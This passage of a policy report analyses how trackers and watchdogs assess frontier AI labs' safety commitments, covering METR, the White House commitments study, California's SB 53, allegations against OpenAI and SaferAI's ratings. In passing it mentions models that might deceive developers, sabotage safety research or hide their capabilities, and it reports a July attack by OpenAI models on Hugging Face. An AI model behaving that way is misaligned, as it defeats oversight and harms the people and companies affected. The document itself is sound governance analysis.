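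METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* mostly records whether a company has published a framework. An early copy, from before OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025, links to eleven documents, one of them marked as xAI's draft. It then lists the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A separate note covers IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

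That note involves only a little judgement. METR had to decide that a general governance summary isn't a framework for severe risks, and another reader of the Seoul text would probably agree.

NVIDIA later published a framework, and METR moved it up the list. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen and two of the four latecomers, Magic and NVIDIA. The six original signatories without one were the same six as in the early copy, so none of the original signatories that had missed the deadline outright had caught up ten months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework, but also that the problem wasn't specific to Chinese companies, since five of the eight signatories without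 one were from elsewhere.

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks goes a step further than the list, to what the documents contain. It looks for nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
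| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Cohere has four.

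METR doesn't convert these into scores out of nine, and such scores would be misleading. "Accountability" covers anything from a plan for board oversight to a plan for outside audits, and every company has some plan of that sort. An element can also be present but weak.

The two approaches gave different results for Meta. METR found every element in Meta's framework, while The Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that hadn't fulfilled every component of the promise. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which keeps a copy of METR's list from March 2026, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and has no later version. Both trackers therefore assessed the same document, and the disagreement can't come from Meta having improved its policy between the two assessments.

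Unlike most graded trackers, METR's *Published company policies* keeps old versions of company policies. It has nine versions of Anthropic's framework, starting with the first in September 2023. Four appeared by the end of 2025 and five in 2026, from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4. Readers can compare these versions, which is the only reliable way to find a promise that has disappeared.

### Scoring sixteen companies on the White House commitments

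By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments, including several that build few or no models, such as Palantir and Salesforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive published attempt to find out whether the signatories had kept their commitments. MIT Technology Review journalist Heikkilä had asked the first seven signatories the same question in 2024 and got answers from six, but had not scored them.

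The commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 items, each a verbatim excerpt. Each commitment has between two items, for rewarding outsiders who report security flaws, and seven, for reporting on a model's capabilities, limits and risks. A company gets 1 for an item if public documents show that it did what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. With 16 companies, there are 480 company-item pairs to score.

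They used only evidence that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024. They searched policies, model reports and papers by hand, and used a language model to look for more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that companies would control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

A 0 can therefore mean either that the company did not do what it promised or that it did so without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, so a company could fulfil the other seven without disclosing it and still score 0 on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend their approach on the grounds that the companies made their promises in public and had declared their support for transparency.

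Two of the four authors scored every pair independently, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. They attributed the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments, doubts about how the commitments applied to particular companies, and differences in how much detail the companies had published. They also wrote more specific rules for each item as the disagreements came up.

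The authors call 75.6% substantial agreement, which is a little generous, since two people can agree by luck. If each of them gave a point to about 53% of the pairs, as the final scores do, they would agree on about half the pairs by chance ($0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, measures how far the scorers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.756 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.51$$

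Before any discussion, two scorers on the same team, working from the same list, reached a level of agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers usually describe this as moderate, but it is a sobering result for a yes-or-no question about a public document.

The raters agreed on one score for each pair after discussion, but a different team might have reached different scores. They had initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 items per company. Some of these disagreements would cancel out in a company's total, so the totals are more reliable than the individual item scores, but a gap of one or two items between companies means very little.

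The final scores, rounded to whole numbers, were these:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items and Anthropic 24, so the order of the top two depends on a single item. OpenAI satisfied 21 more items than Apple, a gap too large to plausibly be scoring noise. Apple also had the least time to satisfy them, as it signed five months before the cut-off.

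The paper gives the average score as 53.3%, but the abstract of the version in the conference proceedings gives 52%, and the sixteen scores in the table average 52.5%. Adobe's score of 37% in the table is probably a misprint, because the paper's averages for the various groups of companies are correct if Adobe scored 50%.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The authors doubt that lack of time explains this second gap, since both groups had more than 15 months, and suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. For example, the White House asked Palantir and Salesforce to protect model weights in the same way as OpenAI,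 although this makes much less sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta, scored zero. The average score is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The first figure must be the right one, because only five companies scored above zero and none of them satisfied more than two of the three items, so the average can't be above 20.8%.

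The rule about public evidence also causes the most trouble here, because a lab that published every detail of its security would be easier to steal from. Wang and colleagues accept this, but answer that at least one company had published something on each item, so the others could do the same.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next to last, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies scoring zero. These low scores are harder to excuse by citing secrecy, since a reward attracts few reports if outsiders don't know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

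The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks even though the commitment didn't apply to them. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was still 83.9%.

One item comes close to measuring safety culture. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Inflection satisfied barely a third of the items overall, while OpenAI, which had the highest total, missed this one. Fourteen companies scored zero, which leaves too little variation for the item alone to serve as a check on a measure of safety culture. But it shows that a company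 can document nearly everything else and leave out whether its safety staff have any power.

### When has a lab kept a promise?

The promises don't define what counts as keeping them, so both the tracker and the White House study needed a definition. A workable one is that a lab has kept a promise if it did what the promise committed it to at the time of signing, by the date or in the situation named, and if public evidence of this would satisfy two raters working separately. Where that evidence is missing, the entry should be "not shown", since the lab may have complied privately.

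xAI, with only a draft in February 2025 and a final version that summer, is the case of a late promise. One could argue that a draft is a framework and that xAI was on time. But a draft doesn't bind the company to anything, and the companies had undertaken to demonstrate by publishing that they were already managing their risks. On the definition above, xAI kept this promise late. A rater who looked only at whether the document existed would have marked xAI differently in March and in September, though nothing in the promise had changed. A tracker avoids this if it records dates.

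Google published its framework on time, but included a disclaimer that some of the measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Johnston noted this disclaimer and Meta's promise to secure its models as far as is "commercially practicable", which he thought amounted to a promise to act in its own interest. He questioned whether the Seoul commitments let companies abandon their promises when others did worse.

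Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company commits not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. Google kept its promise to publish a framework, but the framework makes the paragraph IV commitment conditional. Google has not broken that commitment, which won't be tested until a model reaches a threshold without adequate protections.

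Google's reason for the condition is that some protections do society little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. Penalising a lab for writing down an exception is also awkward when another lab may intend to make the same one without saying so. A tracker can treat the commitment most fairly by marking it as conditional and quoting the condition, so that nobody counts it as equal to an unconditional one.

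Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, published a framework that has little in common with what the Seoul text describes. Signatories were to focus on severe risks, but METR's comparison found that Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Although these are real harms, all except some kinds of malware are very different from the disasters that the other frameworks address. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment.

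Cohere could reply that the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds, and that its models don't match the most advanced ones. The second point is a good reason not to plan for the worst cases yet, but a poor reason to call the document a severe-risk framework. Cohere kept its promise if the promise was only to publish, but not if it included paragraphs II and IV. A tracker that scores each paragraph separately would show this difference, so it is more useful than one that gives a single mark, even if neither judges the document's quality.

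Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty and chose to be lenient, giving credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this for consistency, since they would otherwise have had to weigh everything a company does about children, with no guidance from the White House about what protection means. But they also doubted whether commitments so vague were meaningful at all, which is a reason to doubt high scores for keeping them.

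A lab can also rewrite a promise before having to act on it. The clearest case is the pledges to pause that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and three other labs weakened or dropped. Anthropic still had conditions for halting development when METR compared the labs' frameworks in December 2025, and it published version 3.0 of its framework two months later. Axios reported that the institute's reviewers called the labs' changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

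Johnston had raised a smaller complaint of this kind in 2025, when Anthropic had just put ASL-3, the third of its numbered levels of protections, into effect. He concluded that the next threshold for a model's ability to do AI research would require no security or deployment measures beyond ASL-3, only a positive case from Anthropic that the model was safe from misalignment. He guessed that Anthropic had moved the threshold in its October 2024 policy up a level when it renumbered its thresholds. He was reading the policy from outside and said he found it confusing, so Anthropic may have intended a different change. He would have preferred a lower threshold, at the point where models can do software tasks that take two to eight hours, because Anthropic would then have had some practice at following its policy before the stakes got high.

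A lab that rewrites a promise in its own framework doesn't break that framework, which now contains the new words. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. But that permission covers how they meet the outcomes, and paragraph IV is still what Anthropic signed in May 2024. A tracker that compares the lab with both paragraph IV and the current framework can therefore report, as an open question, whether the rewrite broke the Seoul commitment.

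By the definition above, the lab neither kept nor broke the old promise, because the situation it named never arose while it was in force. The accurate entry would be "withdrawn", with the date and the lab's stated reason. The date matters because withdrawing a promise years before it could bind has little effect on the lab, but withdrawing it when the lab's models are close to the threshold suggests that the lab didn't intend to honour it. Outsiders can only tell which happened if the lab publishes how close its models were.

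The White House commitments had a similar problem from the start. The version the first seven companies signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could have kept releasing models weaker than GPT-4 without any of the commitments applying to them. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. Wang and colleagues avoided the question of which models were covered by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024.

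### The promises of 2026

Wang and colleagues recommended that governments make future commitments precise, aim them at the companies they suit, and have companies publish evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing. Two sets of commitments from 2026 only partly follow this advice.

Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026) reported that AI companies at a February summit in New Delhi promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns severe risks. A tracker could easily check the first, but the second lets companies choose the tools and benchmarks, so almost any test in a second language might satisfy it.

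Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is closer to the Seoul commitments, which all six had already signed, NVIDIA later than the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control in the accord, which creates no legal duty. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

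An outsider could check whether each company has named an auditor and set up a committee. A tracker could record safety culture, such as whether the committee hears bad news and acts on it, only if the company or the auditor published that information. None of the four layers is a promise to stop developing a model, although all six companies had already made that promise by signing the Seoul commitments.

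## Watchdog claims that a lab broke its own safety policy

Unlike the White House accord, SB 53 creates a legal duty. The companies that The Midas Project found to have fallen short of their Seoul commitments risked only bad publicity, but a large developer that departs from its own published framework can now face financial penalties from the state. Evidence that would once have lowered a company's grade may now be used in court.

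### What the law makes enforceable

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) makes a large developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send in a required document, makes a statement that the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

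The duty to comply with a framework is unusual because, as Johnston told Fortune, companies are free to decide the content of their own rules. This gives labs a reason to promise little. Suppose one lab promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, while another promises only to consider outside testing and never does any. Only the first has broken its framework, although its models have had far more outside testing.

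To show that a lab broke its safety policy, a watchdog has to establish which version was in force at the time, whether the model met the condition that triggers the promise, and whether the lab did what it had promised. The watchdog can usually establish the first from saved copies of old policies, but for the other two it depends largely on what the lab publishes about its own model.

Legislators limited this further before the bill passed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments of models that a lab uses only internally. The state receives summaries of those assessments in confidence, so a watchdog can mostly check only models that a lab has released.

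### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days, The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The claim rests on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and ties safeguards to the ratings. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release.

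OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguously worded and said it had clarified the wording in the system card, the safety report published with the model.

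The two sides disagree about what one passage means. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the passage was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a strong objection, because a lab could excuse nearly anything if it could explain what its framework meant in the same document that announces the model. But the passage may have been clumsily worded and still have meant what OpenAI now says it meant. Internal messages from before the release would be good evidence either way, but outsiders don't have them.

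The two sides also disagree about whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion on proxy tests, which measure something related to that ability, and on the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

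OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. In the system card, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was "high" in cybersecurity, but was treating it that way because it couldn't rule this out. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, but concluded that the model lacked that ability. Perhaps the proxy tests were convincing enough to justify the difference. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading.

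The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) still described the matter as a claim by safety experts that OpenAI had disputed.

### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerns a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, including those under SB 53. Section 2.4 covers "risk tiers" in four categories: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assess each new model in all four categories, give it a tier from one to three in each, and apply the mitigations for that tier.

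*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported in September The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had described the relationship in much the same way when it published the newer framework in May. On this reading, the ratings under the older framework are the ones that matter, and the tiers largely restate them.

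That is a fair answer on cyber offense, where OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", its highest level. That rating is at least as informative as a tier. The answer is much weaker on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to The Midas Project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which OpenAI expanded on 9 September to describe the limits of its tests. But without a tier, a reader can't tell which mitigations OpenAI had committed to.

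OpenAI could also have assigned tiers privately. In that case, it would have done part of what section 2.4 describes, and the question would be whether it also had to publish the result. According to Fortune, OpenAI had committed to publishing the assessments. The exemption for models used only internally wouldn't apply, since OpenAI had released all three. Dated records of the tiers, if they exist, would show whether the company did the assessments.

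OpenAI now has two frameworks, and it describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts as its framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the older one might no longer violate the law. That wouldn't defeat the February allegation, which came three months before the newer document existed, but in any later case a watchdog would also have to show that SB 53 covers the broken promise.

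No official decision on either allegation was public by mid-November 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but over a July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition.

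### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that appeared in autumn 2026, grades OpenAI against a different promise, its agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about its October 2025 reorganisation. That reorganisation gave OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement. The website gives a verdict on each subject for which its publishers believe the law and the agreement make OpenAI responsible.

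The site's publisher is very probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, or some of its members. The site doesn't open with a publisher's name, but its writers mention a May 2026 letter to Bonta that "we wrote", and quote its criticism that the board structure lacks "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a press release about its own letter to Bonta that month, makes the point in almost identical words.

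If so, the grader is also a campaigner. EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two of the coalition's members, called on the federal financial regulator to get involved as well. *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* (Russell) reported that the coalition wanted an investigation of OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which the report card also criticises. This doesn't make the site's facts wrong, but a good grade would have undercut the coalition's case.

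The verdict on board governance is "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The first half is based on a term that anyone can check, which gave the Foundation a year to add one director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, so two of its 11 directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board. Two is also the number in the parallel agreement with Delaware, which WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces.

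The second half is opinion. The graders think a board with nine overlapping directors can't put the mission ahead of investors. They may be right, but the attorneys general accepted such a board when they set the number at two. The graders also say OpenAI acted "at the last minute", although the appointment came 48 days before the anniversary of the agreement.

The verdict on safety is "Removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". The term the graders cite requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to halt a model's release. The graders don't show that the Foundation failed to do so, but they note that other watchdogs have questioned whether it has, and add that OpenAI's record this year "suggests it might not". The changed mission statement and the closed teams may well be bad signs, but they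 don't tie either to a term of the agreement.

The site is also inconsistent about dates. Its summary says OpenAI has closed four safety teams since its restructuring a year earlier. The longer text underneath says the closures took roughly two years, starting with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024. At least one of the four closures therefore came before the agreement the site is grading OpenAI against.

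Not For Private Gain (2026), another coalition that follows the restructuring, was more careful in its September update. It saw early warning signs that the nonprofit wasn't overseeing the company as the agreements intended, and said that much of the relevant information wasn't public. It also pointed out that the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, a promise that will be easy to check. The first report was due soon after the restructuring's first anniversary.

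### Allegations, grades and findings

The Midas Project's two complaints are allegations, meaning claims that a particular act broke a particular rule. An allegation can be true or false whether or not anyone rules on it.

A grade is a rater's opinion of how well a lab did, so one rater can give a B and another a D on the same facts without either making a mistake. The report card's verdicts are mostly grades, although "met the minimum requirements" is close to a factual claim.

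An official finding is a decision by a body with authority to apply the rule. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court would decide whether OpenAI owed it. Subpoenas and lawsuits come before that decision and are easy to mistake for it. In October 2026, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says he was still trying to determine whether the company had failed in its responsibilities. His later lawsuit is an allegation, like the watchdog's claim, though one made by the state.

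The closest thing to an official decision under SB 53 favored OpenAI. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. But the duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so the state's statement doesn't resolve either of The Midas Project's complaints.

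News coverage can blur the difference between an allegation and a finding. Fortune revised its February story the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher up and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. A tracker that had copied the first headline would have listed a disputed claim as a violation. The opposite mistake would be to take the attorney general's silence as a sign that OpenAI had complied, because his office won't say whether it is investigating.

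### Why a count of allegations misleads

An allegation that gives a date and names a clause is easier to check than a percentage score. A reader can test the September claim in minutes by looking for the tiers in three system cards, and two readers should get the same answer even if they disagree about whether the omission is illegal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave labs a median score of 18%. To dispute a lab's score, a reader would have to go through 65 weighted items and decide whether each mark and weight was reasonable.

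The date also helps, because OpenAI can revise a system card, as it did with Astra's, and can rewrite a framework. If a watchdog records what both documents contained on the day of release, later edits can't change its claim. But the claim covers very little, since whether a lab publishes the tiers promptly doesn't show how good its safeguards against loss of control are.

The number of such allegations is an unreliable measure of a lab's record. Both of The Midas Project's main complaints of 2026 were against OpenAI, so OpenAI would have two and every other lab none. The total also depends on what counts as one violation. The September complaint is one allegation about three releases, but each release lacked tiers in four categories, for a total of 12 omissions. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release were a violation and $12 million if each omission were.

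The larger problem is that a watchdog chooses where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each break five clauses of their frameworks in a year. A watchdog that reads everything the first lab publishes and a fifth of what the second publishes would expect to find five violations at the first and one at the second. The difference would come from how much the watchdog read, though its staff may have good reasons to read one lab more closely, such as the lab's size or a tip from an employee.

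Differences in what labs publish distort the count in the same direction, because detailed documents give a watchdog more to compare. OpenAI satisfied more items than any other company in the study of the White House commitments, which used only companies' own disclosures. SB 53 partly corrects for this by making it a violation not to publish a required document. But it applies in full only to the largest developers, so a smaller lab can ignore its own safety framework without breaking this law.

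A watchdog could make its counts comparable by choosing the clauses in advance, checking every covered lab at every major release, and publishing both passes and failures. "Missed three of 12 checks" would then mean roughly the same thing for each lab. The counts would still favour labs that promise least in their frameworks, because they measure the share of promises kept, not how much each lab promised.

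## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how much the labs promise in their safety frameworks. Its researchers score how closely each framework matches the way nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk. Since 2025 they have scored only the framework, so a lab gets no credit for good practices that the framework leaves out.

### Marking a document

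Rating a published safety framework is like marking a chemical plant's safety manual. The rater checks whether the owners have written down that there must be an alarm, who answers it and how quickly, but not whether the alarm works. This takes less time than inspecting the plant, and every rater can use the same copy of the manual.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains why SaferAI rates only labs' safety frameworks. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a report on one model may describe something the lab did once. Anthropic, for example, described in 2022 how it looked for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. If a practice like that doesn't appear in the current framework, an outsider can't tell whether the lab still does it. Counting everything labs publish would also favour large labs, which publish much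 more than small ones.

In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, argues that industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk on very similar principles, despite dealing with very different things. Campos and five co-authors adapted these principles to AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), and SaferAI derived its rating items from that paper rather than directly from an aviation or nuclear standard. Three of the six also worked on the ratings. A high mark therefore means that a lab's published text resembles what SaferAI thinks a mature industry would require.

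The adaptation isn't straightforward because older industries improved their practices by learning from accidents, while frontier labs have to plan for abilities their models don't have yet, and some possible accidents would be too severe to recover from. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### Four parts and 65 items

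The items fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: does the lab list the known dangers, look for unknown ones, and work out step by step how a danger could turn into harm?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: does the lab define its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and turn that into thresholds? One set of thresholds should measure the danger, usually by what a model can do, and a matching set should measure how well the protections work. If a model crosses a danger threshold and the protections fall short of theirs, the lab should stop.
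- Risk treatment: does the lab specify its security, its safeguards against misuse and its measures against losing control of a model, and does it keep checking that they work?
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what does the lab tell outsiders?

SaferAI gives each item one of seven marks: 0% if the lab doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A lab gets a lower mark for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

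One item is whether the lab has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every kind of risk it covers. xAI wrote that it wants to avoid more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It set no such limit for losing control of a model, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%. Google DeepMind got 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Meta got 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area.

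The weights multiply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists what appear to be SaferAI's marks from July 2025, with the weights. Decision-making carries a quarter of the governance part and has four equally weighted items. Anthropic got 25% for naming someone responsible for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures to follow after an incident:

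$$\frac{25 + 0 + 75 + 75}{4} = 43.75 \qquad 43.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 2.7$$

Anthropic earned about 2.7 of its 35 points from these four items. Each was worth at most 1.6 points, so scoring one of them at 75% instead of 50% would change the total by less than half a point.

### The rounds of October 2024 and July 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, grading six labs from 0 to 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the system, reserved "strong" for grades above 4. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which counted as "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI got 0 because, Campos said, it had published almost nothing about risk management.

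The second round, on 17 July 2025, covered 12 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and none did better than "weak". These are the scores for the five labs that appear in press reports of both rounds:

| Lab | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (44%) | 35% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% |
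| xAI | 0% | 18% |

The July scores come from TIME's report that day, and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives the same figures for Anthropic and Meta. Google DeepMind's 28% is an estimate based on Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reported that the lab scored twice as high as Meta in the first round.

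Campos gave different reasons for the falls in Anthropic's and Google's ratings. Days before Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, it removed from its framework commitments to tackle insider threats before releasing models of that calibre. "That's very bad process," Campos told TIME. He said that Google makes few solid commitments in its policies, and he criticised it for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information.

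Neither explanation accounts for much of the drop. To lower Anthropic's total by nine points, the score for risk treatment, the part that covers security, would have to fall by 36 points, and protection against insiders is only one of many subjects there. Releasing Gemini 2.5 without a model report can't have lowered Google DeepMind's score if SaferAI marked only the text of its framework.

The change of method probably mattered more. The first round counted all public documents, including model reports and research papers, while the second counted only frameworks, in more detail. SaferAI told TIME that the more detailed method explained some of the differences. The narrower scope could also hurt Anthropic and Google DeepMind most, since Stein-Perlman's scorecard gave them the two highest marks for safety research that same month. Google DeepMind told TIME that the reports didn't take all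 of its safety work into account.

The rises are easier to believe because Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks between the two rounds, though xAI's was only a draft. But the method changed for them too, so the size of their gains means little.

### Twelve labs and 780 marks

Stelling and colleagues then published the full study, which SaferAI revised in 2026. It covers the twelve Seoul signatories that had published a framework, with 65 marks for each, or 780 in all:

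| Lab | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
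| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best mark on every item | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The totals are the averages of the four parts, apart from rounding differences. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

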